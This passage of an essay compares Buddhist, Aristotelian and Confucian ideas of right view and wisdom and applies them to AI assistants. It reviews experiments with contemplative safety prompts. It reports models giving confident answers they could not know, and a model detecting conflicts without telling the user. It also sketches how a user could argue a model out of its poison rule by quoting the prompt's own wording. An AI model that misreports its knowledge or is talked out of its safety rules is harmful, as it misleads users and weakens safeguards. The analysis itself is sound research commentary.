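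Paul Fuller's *The Notion of Diṭṭhi in Theravāda Buddhism* (2005) rejects both readings and argues that right view is a detached way of seeing that changes how a person acts. On his account, someone who holds a true belief with craving has wrong view, and the poems attack that craving. *Dīrgha-āgama Studies* reads the poems similarly. It argues that right view lets a person recognise the craving in dogmatism, so going beyond views is an application of right view.

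MN 117 supports Fuller more than its examples suggest. In it, the Buddha distinguishes two sorts of right view. The lower is a list of beliefs about actions and the next world, while the higher is discernment itself and includes no such list. *Discernment* likewise describes right view as using the four noble truths to sort one's experience, which takes more than knowing them in theory.

In *right view vs true statements* (Love of All Wisdom, 2020), the philosopher Amod Lele gives two examples of true beliefs held in the wrong way. The monk Khemaka no longer regards anything as his self, but he still has a sense of "I am" and says he isn't fully awakened. Lele himself was so angry about George W. Bush that he couldn't see the situation clearly, though he still thinks his beliefs were correct. He points out that there are infinitely many true statements, and an angry person keeps returning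 to the ones that enrage him most. An assistant could be similarly selective without any anger. If its answer about a politician describes only failures, the user will come away with a false picture even if every sentence is true.

Lele thinks Fuller goes too far in claiming that right view isn't a view at all. He finds little evidence for this in the texts, which regularly emphasize seeing things as they are. He seems right, because otherwise a person who calmly believed that actions have no consequences would have right view. Another weakness of Fuller's reading is that the canon grew over a long period, so the poems may be inconsistent with the rest of it. And even if Fuller has understood the texts correctly, they could be wrong about detachment, since someone who learns that a factory is poisoning a river may have good reason to be angry.

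Without its overstatement, Fuller's reading gives two separate standards for an assistant. The assistant should assert only what is true or well supported, and it should hold those views in a way that lets it notice contrary evidence.

In AN 10.93, the Buddha's lay follower Anāthapiṇḍika holds a right view without clinging to it. Some wanderers tell him their views. One says that the world is eternal and that only this view is true. Anāthapiṇḍika answers that each view came from careless thinking or from somebody else's words, so it is impermanent and a source of stress. They ask for his own view, and he says that whatever arises from conditions is impermanent, stressful and not the self. They reply that he must then be clinging to something stressful too. He says that he also sees the way out of it, and they have no answer. He stated his view plainly and accepted that his criticism of other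 views also applied to it.

### Nāgārjuna's claim to have no thesis

Nāgārjuna calls things "empty" because they lack an independent nature. In the *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā* he writes that the Buddhas taught emptiness as the giving up of all views, and that people who turn emptiness into a view are incurable (13.8). In the last verse he bows to the Buddha, who out of compassion taught people to abandon all views (27.30). The seventh-century commentator Candrakīrti compares the incurable person to a customer who hears that a shopkeeper has nothing to sell and asks to buy some of that nothing. Nāgārjuna also borrows the snake simile from MN 22 to warn that emptiness, wrongly grasped, destroys slow-witted people (24.11).

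Critics accused Nāgārjuna of refuting himself, and he states their objection at the start of the *Vigrahavyāvartanī* ("Dispelling of Disputes"). They argued that if everything is empty, then so is the statement that everything is empty, and an empty statement can't refute anything. If that statement isn't empty, it is a counterexample to itself.

Nāgārjuna replies that his statement is empty, but that this only means it depends on causes and conditions. A cart and a pot are also empty in this sense, yet the cart carries wood and the pot holds water (verse 22). An empty statement can likewise serve its purpose. He also says that he would be at fault if he had a thesis, but he has none (verse 29).

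The first part is a good answer, because the critics had assumed without argument that only something with an independent nature can have any effect. The second part is harder to accept, since "I have no thesis" sounds like a thesis. The Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa (1357–1419) took it to mean only that Nāgārjuna has no thesis that presupposes independent natures, though he has plenty of ordinary ones. Others think Nāgārjuna asserts nothing at all and only draws out contradictions in his opponents' positions. Sextus took this broader view of his own sceptical formulas, comparing them to purgative drugs that leave the body along with the illness (*Outlines* 1.206). Tsongkhapa's reading seems more plausible, because Nāgārjuna spends seventy verses defending what he has said.

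Candrakīrti describes a customer who, when told that a shopkeeper has nothing to sell, asks to be given the nothing. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it ended every answer by saying that all its beliefs are provisional. That is one more general belief, and it helps a user no more than a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Nāgārjuna's cart and pot are a better model, because they depend on causes and conditions but can still carry wood and hold water. Likewise, an assistant's statement about a drug dose depends on a label, on its training and perhaps on a search. The assistant can say so, and the statement is still useful.

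### Eel-wriggling

Someone could try to avoid attachment by never taking a position. In *The Brahmā Net* (DN 1), the Buddha calls people who do this eel-wrigglers. When asked whether something is good or bad, they reply that they don't say it is so, or otherwise, or not so. *The Brahmā Net* attributes this to "fear or stupidity". One eel-wriggler is afraid of being wrong, another of becoming attached to his answer, and another of cross-examination, while the fourth is dull.

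The eel-wriggler who fears attachment avoids views for what looks like a Buddhist reason, but the Buddha still criticises him. Fear determines what he says, just as craving determines what a dogmatist says. An assistant that won't tell a user whether the climate is warming, in case somebody complains, is more like the eel-wriggler who fears cross-examination.

In MN 74, a wanderer named Dīghanakha says that he accepts no view, and the Buddha asks whether he accepts that one. The Buddha grants that Dīghanakha is closer to detachment than someone who accepts every view. But a man who insists that only his own position is true will quarrel with people who accept all or some views, even if his position is that he accepts none. The Buddha adds that a monk whose mind is free sides with no one and disputes with no one, but still uses ordinary language without clinging to it.

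### Four ways to answer a question

The Buddha also declined to answer certain questions, and it isn't obvious how this differs from eel-wriggling. One difference is that he had specific reasons for setting aside specific questions. In MN 63, the discourse with the poisoned arrow, his reason is that the answers wouldn't help to end suffering. In MN 72, a wanderer named Vacchagotta asks where an awakened person reappears after death. The Buddha asks him which direction an extinguished fire has gone. No direction is correct, because the question assumes the fire went somewhere.

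Another difference is that the Buddha answered many other questions directly. In AN 4.42, translated in *Questions*, he says some questions call for a flat answer, some for analysis, some for a question in return, and some for being put aside. *Appendix One* quotes examples from an ancient commentary. If someone asks whether the eye is like the ear, one should ask in what sense, because the answer is no if they mean seeing and yes if they mean impermanence. If someone asks whether the soul is the same as the body, one should put the question aside, because the Buddha left it unanswered. The translator Piya Tan notes that a question in return can also help people find the answer for themselves. Tan says the questions to put aside are "wrongly put", meaning trick questions and questions with no spiritual benefit.

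Most questions that people ask an assistant can be sorted in the same way.

| The user asks | Treatment | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Can I mix bleach and ammonia to clean the bath? | Answer flatly | No. The mixture gives off toxic gas. |
| Is red wine good for the heart? | Analyse | Heavy drinking harms the heart. Some studies found that light drinkers had less heart disease, but they may have been healthier for other reasons. |
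| Should I lend my brother the money? | Ask back | Could you manage if he never repaid it? |
| Which lottery number is due this week? | Set aside | No number is ever due, because each draw is independent of the earlier ones. |

How an assistant should treat a question also depends on what it already knows. If a man asks whether he can stop taking his medicine, the assistant should ask which medicine it is. But if he has already said that he has type 1 diabetes and means his insulin, it should tell him no at once.

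In AN 3.67 the Buddha says that a person who gives a question the wrong treatment isn't fit to talk with. That is harsh, but the mistakes are easy to recognise in assistants. An assistant that analyses the bleach question at length may leave the user thinking the danger is debatable. One that answers flatly that red wine is good for the heart presents a disputed finding as fact. One that sets aside the question about the brother as "a personal decision" is eel-wriggling, since the woman asked because she has to decide.

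The category of questions to set aside needs some changes for an assistant, because a question with no spiritual benefit can still be a good one. A user who asks whether the universe is eternal may just be curious, and an assistant can explain that it was extremely hot and dense about 13.8 billion years ago and that nobody knows what came before, if anything did. The Buddha's reason in MN 63 concerned a monk who had joined the order to end suffering, but users have many different purposes. His reason in MN 72 applies much better to an assistant, because a question with a false assumption is defective whoever asks it.

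The Buddha's silence also doesn't suit an assistant, which can tell the person asking why it won't answer yes or no. In SN 44.10, from the Connected Discourses, Vacchagotta asks whether there is a self. The Buddha says nothing until Vacchagotta has left, then explains to his attendant Ānanda that either answer would have misled the man.

### What clinging could mean in a model

Researchers can look for the behaviour that craving produces in people without settling whether a model has cravings. One sign would be a model defending an answer because it had already given that answer. Kumaran and colleagues found something like this in an experiment where models changed their answers less often when their own first choice was shown to them.

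A more direct test would give a model the same claim and the same contrary evidence twice, once with the claim labelled as its own and once as another model's. Suppose it starts out 80 per cent confident both times, and the evidence lowers its confidence to 40 per cent when the claim is another model's but only to 65 per cent when the claim is its own. The odds fall by a factor of 6 for the other model's claim, from 4:1 to 2:3, but only by a factor of about 2 for its own. The difference measures how far the model favours its own view. The test is fair only if the model sees the same reasoning behind the claim both times, because it's sensible to trust a careful calculation more than a bare assertion.

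An assistant can also be right and still behave like the debaters in Sn 4.8. Suppose a user planning a trip mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If she is looking for an embassy, the assistant should tell her that the capital is Canberra. If she only wants to know about beaches, a brief correction is enough, and three paragraphs of proof would put winning the argument ahead of helping her plan the trip.

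Clinging might also mean treating a stance as part of one's identity. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a survey of 42 questions about human nature, truth, morality and the world, then repeated it after giving each model a one-sentence identity. The sentence "You are a tax accountant" moved the models toward a human-centred view of nature, a subject unrelated to tax. The identity of an accountant who helps clients evade taxes moved them further on moral and social questions. With no assigned identity, two runs of the same model differed on 13 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 22 per cent for two different models.

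These results suggest that a model's stated worldview is fairly easy to change, so the model may not cling to it. It may instead adopt whatever opinions suit the role. That is also a poor way to hold a view, because a job title isn't evidence about nature. But the survey recorded only what the models said, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether these answers match anything inside the models that guides their behaviour elsewhere.

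Firmness alone isn't a sign of clinging. An assistant that still says the earth is round after twenty objections is responding correctly if none of them contained evidence. It should also keep refusing to help with a poisoning, however ingenious the user's argument. Developers can reconsider a safety rule later, when they have time to examine the reasons and consult other people. During a conversation with someone who wants the poison, the assistant still needs the rule, just as the traveller in the Buddha's simile needs the raft until he has crossed the river.

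### Prompts built on Buddhist principles

Some researchers have tried to give models this sort of detachment directly. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose building four principles into AI systems. *Mindfulness* means monitoring one's own reasoning, *emptiness* means treating beliefs and goals as provisional, *non-duality* means not drawing a rigid line between self and others, and *boundless care* means concern for the suffering of all beings.

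In a first test, GPT-4o answered 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful prompts, both as written and with six different sets of instructions. It then graded its own answers from 0 to 100.

| Instructions | Average score | Gain over no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
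| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Emptiness, the principle closest to not clinging to views, helped least, and its gain wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). Prior relaxation is a version of emptiness in which the model first writes down its likely biases and the limits of its knowledge. It did better, perhaps because it gives the model a specific task. The gain for emptiness may still be real. All seven conditions used the same 100 requests, but Laukkonen and colleagues analysed the conditions as if they were separate groups. Comparing the answers request by request would probably have been a more sensitive test.

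The grading is a bigger problem. Half of the score was for acknowledging uncertainty, depth of wisdom, an empathetic tone and constructive guidance, and the combined instructions explicitly asked for several of these qualities. It is quite possible that this half rose by about 31 points and the other half didn't change, which would explain the whole 15-point gain. When a student asked for help with cheating, the plain model refused in one sentence, while the model with the boundless care instructions sympathised and offered five suggestions. The second reply is more helpful, but neither helped the student cheat. The experiment also had no comparison prompt that asked the model to think carefully without using Buddhist ideas.

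The 2026 study, which shares two authors with the earlier one, used a better measure. It put 300 harmful requests to the eight models used in the survey, and another model judged only whether each reply was safe. Without an added prompt, two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly always safe, and the other five gave safe replies 36 to 72 per cent of the time. A 171-word contemplative prompt raised the rate sharply and caused few extra refusals of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Telling the models that they helped clients evade taxes also made their replies safer, but largely because they refused more requests of all kinds.

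This is much stronger evidence that the prompt helps, though the reason is less clear. The researchers cut off replies at 256 tokens, so a model that opened with compassionate reflections may sometimes have reached the limit before writing anything dangerous. Sixty-message conversations between two copies of a model also made later replies safer. The gain was larger when the conversation had turned to the spiritual language that researchers call the "spiritual bliss" attractor. But the spiritual conversations came mostly from different models than the other conversations, and for DeepSeek V4 Flash a conversation about arithmetic also helped.

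With the contemplative prompt, the models also became more likely to endorse the view that truth is relative, which is not what the Buddha teaches in Sn 4.12. They may only have been echoing an instruction to treat beliefs as provisional. If the change goes deeper, the prompt could make an assistant less willing to say that a false claim about vaccines is false. Researchers could check this by testing models with and without the prompt on factual accuracy, on how often they yield to objections that offer no evidence, and on how often they update on good evidence. With the prompt, a detached assistant should update more often on good evidence but yield no more often to bare objections, while a relativist one would probably give way to both.

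Tests by other teams are still at an early stage. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for comparing models on mental health tasks, but the part for handling contemplative prompts was under development.

Neither experiment tested the prompts against a persistent user. The 2025 emptiness instructions tell the model to treat the directives in its constitution as guidelines that depend on context. A user could quote that line back to the model, point out that its rule about poisons is also a directive, and argue that this rule depends on context too, much as Ariṭṭha argued from the soft carpets. Both experiments scored replies to single requests, so they can't show how often this would work.

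## Is wisdom the same thing in the three traditions?

The researchers who put Buddhist principles into a prompt called their approach "contemplative wisdom". English translators also use "wisdom" for Aristotle's *sophia* and *phronesis*, the Confucian *zhi* and the Buddhist *prajñā*. If these four words mean the same thing, one test of wisdom could cover them all. Otherwise, a developer who wants a wise assistant has to decide which kind to aim for.

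### *Zhi*: knowing people and knowing right from wrong

In the *Analects*, a pupil named Fan Chi asks Confucius about wisdom twice and gets different answers. In 6.22 Confucius says that wisdom is working for what is right for the people, and respecting ghosts and spirits while keeping one's distance from them. He gives an example of the opposite in 5.18, where he asks what sort of wisdom the minister Zang Wenzhong showed by building an ornate hall for a tortoise kept for divination.

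In Analects 12.22, Confucius tells Fan Chi that goodness is caring for people and wisdom is knowing people. Fan Chi doesn't understand, so Confucius adds that a ruler who promotes the straight over the crooked can make the crooked straight. Still confused, Fan Chi asks another pupil, Zixia, who explains that when the sage king Shun picked a good minister from the crowd, people without goodness kept away. Wisdom here is the ability to judge character well enough to appoint the right person. In 2.10, Confucius says this can be done by looking at what a man does, why he does it, and where he feels at ease.

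Mencius explains where this ability comes from (2A6). He says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, without first thinking of a reward from the parents. He concludes that everyone has four such responses. *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (Ramsey 2018) lists them as compassion, shame, respect, and the ability to approve and disapprove. The last, also called the sense of right and wrong, develops into *zhi*. The child at the well is good evidence for compassion, but Mencius offers no similar case for the sense of right and wrong.

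Ramsey calls the four responses "sprouts", which suggests that wisdom grows from something immature. The blog post *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6* argues that Mencius's word, *duan*, means only a starting point, and that people become good by more often expressing a response they already have. If the sense of right and wrong is a sprout of *zhi* rather than only a starting point, a child's judgments may need correcting as well as encouraging.

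Brys (2023) points out in *Epistemology in the Mencius* that Mencius says very little about what *zhi* is. But his remarks about knowing mostly concern abilities. Knowing ritual includes being able to perform it, and when Mencius claims to "know words" (2A2), he means that he can tell from a one-sided speech what the speaker has failed to see. Chen (2016), in *Knowledge and Conduct*, finds much the same in Xunzi, for whom knowing how and knowing *who* matter more than knowing facts. Xunzi says that some people can create order, but no rules can do so by themselves.

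### *Prajñā*: seeing how things are

Aristotle counts good household management as a form of phronesis (1141b31–33), but in AN 8.54 the Buddha doesn't call it wisdom. A layman named Dīghajāṇu says he enjoys family life, sandalwood and money, and asks for advice that suits him. The Buddha tells him to be skilful at his work, guard his earnings, keep good friends and live within his income. He then lists four things that will benefit Dīghajāṇu in future lives. The last is *paññā* (wisdom), which he defines as discernment of how things arise and pass away.

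In SN 22.59, the objects of this discernment are impermanence, suffering and the absence of a self. The Buddha questions five monks about the body, and they agree that it is impermanent, that what is impermanent is painful, and that it makes no sense to regard such a thing as "mine" or "my self". He repeats the questions for feelings, perceptions, mental habits and consciousness. Later Mahāyāna texts add a fourth object, emptiness, which is the lack of any independent nature. In the *Heart Sūtra*, wisdom reveals that these five parts of a person are empty, and so are suffering and the path that ends it.

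DN 33 lists hearing, reflection and meditation as three sources of wisdom. A person might hear that all feelings pass, work out why they must, and then watch them pass in meditation until she stops treating them as hers. Even seeing the truth clearly may not be enough for full awakening. In SN 12.68, the monk Nārada says he has seen what nirvana is but isn't fully awakened, and compares himself to a thirsty traveller who can see the water in a well but has no rope or bucket.

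The commentator Buddhaghosa (fifth century CE) distinguishes wisdom from ordinary awareness by describing three people looking at a pile of coins. A child sees that they are round and patterned. A villager also knows that they can buy things. Wisdom is like the knowledge of the third person, a money-changer, who can tell which coins are genuine and where each was made.

### Comparing the four

| | What the person knows | What it is for | How people acquire it | Can its owner act badly? |
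|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sophia* | The highest things and their first principles | Its own sake, as part of happiness | Teaching, and a grasp of first principles | Aristotle doesn't rule it out |
| *Phronesis* | Particular situations and what is good for people | Acting well | Experience, together with good character | No |
| *Zhi* | People, and right and wrong | Treating and governing people rightly | Study and teachers, building on an inborn sense (Mencius) | To some extent |
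| *Prajñā* | Impermanence, suffering and not-self, or emptiness | Ending suffering | Hearing, reflection and meditation | Less and less as it deepens |

The last column needs explaining because the Confucian texts are hard to reconcile on whether a wise person can act badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *ren* (goodness) in its broad sense includes wisdom, so a fully good person is also wise. It doesn't follow that a wise person is good, and Confucius says in 15.33 that someone who gains something through wisdom will lose it if he isn't good enough to keep it. Slingerland thinks Confucius accepted a weak version of the unity of the virtues, in which a truly good person needs some of every virtue but may have more of one than another. Aristotle held a stronger version, in which anyone with phronesis has all the moral virtues.

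A courtier used this distinction between goodness and wisdom to make excuses for the king of Qi (*Mencius* 2B9). He argued that the Duke of Zhou wasn't good if he knew his brother would rebel, and wasn't wise if he didn't know. Mencius answers that the duke didn't know, and that it was natural for him to trust his elder brother. The duke was a model of wisdom, yet he could misjudge his brother without being a bad man.

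In Buddhist thought, the effect of wisdom on conduct depends on how far a person's insight has developed. In DN 4 the brahman Soṇadaṇḍa says that wisdom and good conduct clean each other, as one hand washes the other, and the Buddha agrees. Sn 2.1 says that someone who has reached the first stage of awakening may still do wrong but can't conceal it. Only complete insight removes greed and hatred altogether.

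### Do the words name one thing?

Aristotle's distinction between sophia and phronesis is the main difficulty for the view that all four words name the same thing, which each culture describes in its own way. He says that people credit Thales with sophia but deny that he had phronesis. Anyone who holds the view has to explain why Aristotle was mistaken about two words in his own language.

The opposite position is that the words name different things, and translators hide this by using "wisdom" for all of them. Chinese Buddhists faced this problem long before English translators did. A twelfth-century glossary credits the translator Xuanzang with a rule that *prajñā* should stay in Sanskrit, because the Chinese word for wisdom sounded light and shallow beside it. But other translators did use *zhi*, and Confucians argued with Buddhists for centuries about whether a wise person would leave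 his parents to become a monk. They could hardly have had that argument if their ideas of wisdom had nothing in common.

The third position, that the words overlap in role but not in content, explains more. Slingerland defends something like it for Aristotle and Confucius. In *Analects* 4.10 the gentleman has no fixed preferences for or against anything and sides with what is right. Slingerland says this resembles phronesis, which doesn't work by fixed rules either. The two traditions train people in different practices and justify them differently, since Confucius appeals to the will of Heaven and Aristotle to a theory of human nature. Slingerland answers MacIntyre's doubts about comparing the traditions by arguing that people in both live in the same world of bodies and things, so they can test their claims against more than their own vocabulary.

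This works well for *zhi* and phronesis but less well for *prajñā*, which Slingerland doesn't discuss. A ruler can't decide whom to appoint from insight into impermanence alone. A better Buddhist counterpart to phronesis is *upāya*, or skilful means, the Buddha's ability to fit his teaching to the listener. Slingerland compares it with *Analects* 11.22, where Confucius gives two pupils opposite advice. According to the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*, a Mahāyāna text, wisdom and skilful means are each bondage without the other. *Prajñā* is closer in role to sophia, since each is an understanding of how things fundamentally are. But Aristotle valued sophia for its own sake, whereas MN 43 says that the purpose of *paññā* includes giving things up.

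### Whom do people call wise?

Ordinary people might agree about wisdom even if philosophers use different terms. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) asked about 2,700 people from 16 communities, including South African Zulu speakers, Meitei people in India and American students. Each participant compared one person with nine others, and the ten included a scientist, a doctor, a politician, a religious person, a 12-year-old and the participant. For each pair, participants imagined both people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer, and said which of them would be more likely to do 19 things, such as think logically or care for others' feelings. The Japanese and some of the Indian participants made fewer comparisons. Participants then rated how wise each person was.

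The answers fell into two groups, and those within each group tended to rise and fall together. The first, *reflective orientation*, includes thinking before acting, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, *socio-emotional awareness*, includes caring for others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. The same two groups appeared in all eight cultural regions that Rudnev and colleagues compared.

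Reflection mattered more to the wisdom ratings, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.23 for socio-emotional awareness. Among people who seemed equally reflective, the more caring ones usually got slightly *lower* ratings for wisdom. The published estimates imply that one more unit of socio-emotional awareness changed the rating by roughly

−0.15 + 0.09 × *r*,

where *r* is how far above average the person's reflectiveness was on the researchers' scale. Awareness of feelings therefore counted in a person's favour only when *r* was above about 1.7. This fits *Analects* 12.22, where caring for people is the mark of goodness and knowing people is the mark of wisdom. But the two dimensions were strongly correlated, at 0.84 in China and 0.88 in India, which makes it hard to separate their effects there.

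Rudnev and colleagues suggest that the two dimensions may explain why philosophers distinguish theoretical from practical wisdom. People may associate sophia with reflection and phronesis with socio-emotional awareness, or reflection may contribute to both. Neither suggestion is convincing, because every question was about a difficult choice. Aristotle says that nobody deliberates about things that can't be otherwise, which are the objects of sophia. Controlling one's emotions and applying experience to a hard decision both belong to phronesis.

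The study was even less likely to detect *prajñā*. The item closest to Buddhist detachment was "disengage from the situation and let it unfold as it does". The researchers dropped it because it was nearly unrelated to either dimension and because it described inaction, while the question asked what a person would do. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it left the final scales with nothing about letting go.

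The results are still good evidence of a widely shared idea of sound judgment. The participants were recruited by convenience sampling, but they differed greatly in age, education and religion, so their agreement is unlikely to be an accident. The philosophers' terms may nevertheless differ in meaning, because people can call someone wise for different reasons. An Aristotelian might admire an elderly doctor for her decisions about patients, while a Buddhist might admire her for her lack of attachment to her reputation.

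### Do machines lack metacognition?

Igor Grossmann, one of the psychologists behind that study, also co-wrote *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, February 2026), which applies the psychology of wisdom to machines. The article argues that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, such as when the values involved have no common scale or nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories, but these often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice in some situations.

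A wise person therefore also needs *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and manage her own thinking. She has to find the information her rules of thumb require, choose between rules that conflict, and check that the result makes sense. In one of the article's examples, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She recognises what she doesn't know, seeks another perspective, considers whether it applies to this patient, and defers to it. Johnson and colleagues call such skills "perspectival metacognition" and consider them the weak link in current AI. In a May 2025 draft, they had written more bluntly that AIs "are not wise".

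The studies they cite for these failings date from 2024 and 2025, and newer results only partly support them. Models monitor themselves to some extent. Claude Code, for example, detected most of the conflicts in one set of research questions but often didn't report them to the user, so the weakness there was in acting on what it detected.

Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that no amount of training will give current models human-level metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language will teach a squirrel to talk. Evidence from 2026 makes this comparison look doubtful. A short instruction made GPT-5 report conflicts far more often, although its accuracy fell. Whether models asked for more information also depended heavily on the software around them. Unlike a squirrel, these models seem to have some of the required abilities but not to use them reliably unless prompted.

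Research tasks usually have right answers, though, whereas perspectival metacognition is for problems where values conflict. The tests of moral judgment come closer to measuring it, and their results better support the article's pessimism. Models changed their ranking of wrongs when the options were reordered, and rewording the chemical-leak scenario could reverse what they did. A system that monitored its own reasoning well should detect that it was treating the same case differently.

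Another problem is that a dishonest person could have all of these skills. A good fraudster knows the limits of his knowledge, studies his victim's point of view and imagines how the plan could fail. In Aristotle's terms, metacognition without good aims would be a refined form of cleverness. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most psychological theories of wisdom also include concern for others. They hope that wise machines will have it too, because people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. But those people grew up among others whose trust they needed, and the correlation may not hold for a machine trained differently.

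### Which wisdom could a test measure?

Johnson and colleagues note that existing tests of metacognition in models mostly measure how well confidence matches accuracy. This is fairly close to *Analects* 2.17, where knowing means recognising what one does and doesn't know. They propose adding realistic dilemmas and having judges score the reasoning as well as the answer. Such tests would measure the deliberative part of phronesis, though a model might reason well in a test and act differently during a task.

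Nobody seems to have tested models on what Confucius tells Fan Chi, but it wouldn't be hard. Suppose a company hired all 200 applicants for a training scheme and recorded how they were doing three years later. Researchers could give a model the original applications and interview transcripts, ask it to pick the best 20, and compare its choices with those of experienced managers. They would need to check that the later records were fair, since a model could score well by learning the managers' prejudices. Mencius's "knowing words" has come closer to being tested, in the experiment with sponsored YouTube segments. Models there often failed to discount what a speaker said when the speaker had something to sell.

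None of these tests would measure *sophia*, which requires understanding how the parts of a subject depend on its first principles. Questioning a model about its proofs would be a better test. *Prajñā* is the hardest to test. A written exam can cover what a person learns from hearing and reflection, and a model could easily answer the Buddha's questions in SN 22.59 as the five monks did. But someone who had only memorised the answers would get the same marks as Nārada, who saw the water in the well but had not drunk it, and as someone who had drunk it.

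## Can a model have these virtues or only imitate them?

A model that answers the Buddha's questions correctly may only have memorised the answers, and similar doubts apply to other virtues. Two assistants might admit a mistake in the same words, one because accuracy matters to it and the other because admissions scored well in training. Thinkers in all three traditions knew of people who did the right thing without being good, and each tradition had a way of telling the difference.

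### Three tests of real virtue

Aristotle says that a person can write something grammatical by chance or because somebody told him what to write, but is a grammarian only if he does it from his own knowledge (1105a22–26). He thinks virtue requires a person to know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging state (1105a31–33), while the crafts require only the knowledge (1105b1–3).

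Aristotle is discussing virtues of character here, and he counts truthfulness among them. He says that someone who loves truth and tells it when nothing is at stake will be even more truthful when something is at stake (1127b3–5).

Confucius calls the village worthy the "thief of virtue" (*Analects* 17.13), and Mencius explains why (7B37). The village worthy follows the customs of the day, seems loyal and honest, and pleases everyone. Critics can find no particular fault in him, and he thinks he is in the right. Mencius says Confucius hated such people for the same reason he hated weeds that look like young grain. The village worthy steals virtue because people take him for a good man and stop looking for a better one.

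Popularity is therefore a poor test. When Zigong asks about a man whom everyone in the village likes, Confucius says it would be better if the good villagers liked him and the bad ones disliked him (*Analects* 13.24). Similarly, a high rating for an assistant counts for much more when it comes from an accountant who has checked the figures than from a man whose business plan the assistant has just praised.

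The Buddha defines action as intention (AN 6.63). In MN 78, a wanderer claims that a person is perfect if he does no evil in deed, word, intention or livelihood. The Buddha replies that a baby lying on its back would then be perfect, since it can do little more than wriggle. Likewise, a filter that stops a model's insults from reaching anyone does not make the model virtuous.

In the same discourse, the Buddha says that the best monk is virtuous but doesn't identify with his virtue. Buddhists deny that a lasting self owns the virtue, and Buddhaghosa writes that there are deeds but no doer. Buddhists therefore can't object to virtue in a machine merely because it has no lasting self. But in Buddhist psychology intention occurs only with consciousness, so a system that experienced nothing would have no intentions to judge.

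### When imitation becomes real

People often start by imitating. Aristotle holds that we become just by doing just acts, so learners must act justly before they are just (1105a17–21). Mencius says that a man who wears the sage king Yao's clothes, speaks his words and acts as he did is a Yao (6B2). He also says that some powerful rulers borrowed goodness, and asks how anyone would know it wasn't theirs if they kept it long enough (7A30). The twelfth-century commentator Zhu Xi read this as criticizing the rulers for having fooled even themselves.

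Xunzi is the most favourable to manufactured virtue, because he thinks all the virtue people have comes from training. He says in chapter 23 that people become good through *wei*, or deliberate effort, a word that can also mean "artificial" or "fake".

Aristotle adds that learning takes time because it has to become part of a person. Beginners can string together the statements of a science without yet knowing the science, and he compares people who talk like this to actors on a stage (1147a21–24). The comparison suits language models, which developers train to play a character and which can slip into other characters. Brink Lindsey discusses this with his son Jack, an Anthropic researcher, in his podcast *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026).

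### Reliable abilities and the love of truth

On Sosa's account, a machine that reliably gets answers right can have an intellectual virtue even if it has no inner life. Pritchard would still ask whether the machine valued the truth, as he does about a lawyer who only wants to win.

The theologian Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, distinguishes two ways of judging AI. One is to ask from the outside whether its behaviour meets human standards. The other is to treat it as a subject and judge it by the choices open to it, which requires it to be conscious and have some freedom to choose. He leaves open whether any AI will meet either condition. He argues that a conscious AI's virtues would probably differ from ours because it would have a different body, needs and memory. Even behaviour we recognised as virtuous could have an unfamiliar motive.

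"Love of truth" can mean a feeling or a settled order of priorities. Nobody can yet test whether a model has the feeling, but researchers can test its priorities in cases where seeking the truth and pursuing another goal would lead to different behavior. They can see whether the model drops a pleasing answer when the evidence contradicts it, or checks a claim that nobody would challenge. Pritchard's lawyer would fail such a test as soon as the truth hurt his client. A model that passed would have the part of love of truth that people rely on, though it might still lack what makes the trait admirable in a person.

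### Does training reward only the look of confidence?

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that preference training produces something close to the opposite of love of truth. A user asks when a package will arrive, and a model with no tracking data says three to five business days. In October 2024 a commercial model told a user that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, and admitted only when challenged that it couldn't know the time. DeVilling attributes this to raters, who prefer complete, assured answers and penalise admissions of ignorance, so models learn to sound as if they know.

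The argument relies on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. DeVilling applies this to the way training produces answers rather than to a model's motives, so an answer can be bullshit even if the model has no motives.

A well-calibrated model can be 70 per cent confident and still write "The answer is X", so good calibration wouldn't solve the problem. DeVilling wants a model's wording to match its confidence.

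DeVilling is right about the incentive but overstates it by claiming that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters catch some errors, and developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. This training rewards correct answers, though it may not reward honest doubt. Models also have information about their own reliability that they don't always express. Most of the questions GPT-5-mini declined were ones it would have got wrong, so it wasn't completely indifferent to truth.

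Starting with rewards also doesn't rule out caring about the truth later. Children often learn for praise, and Aristotle agrees with Plato that a good upbringing teaches people to take pleasure in the right things (1104b11–13). DeVilling's own remedy is to reward confidence that the evidence justifies. If it works, the fault lies in current training methods, and a machine could at least learn to reliably claim no more than it knows.

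### Is an assistant only a vessel?

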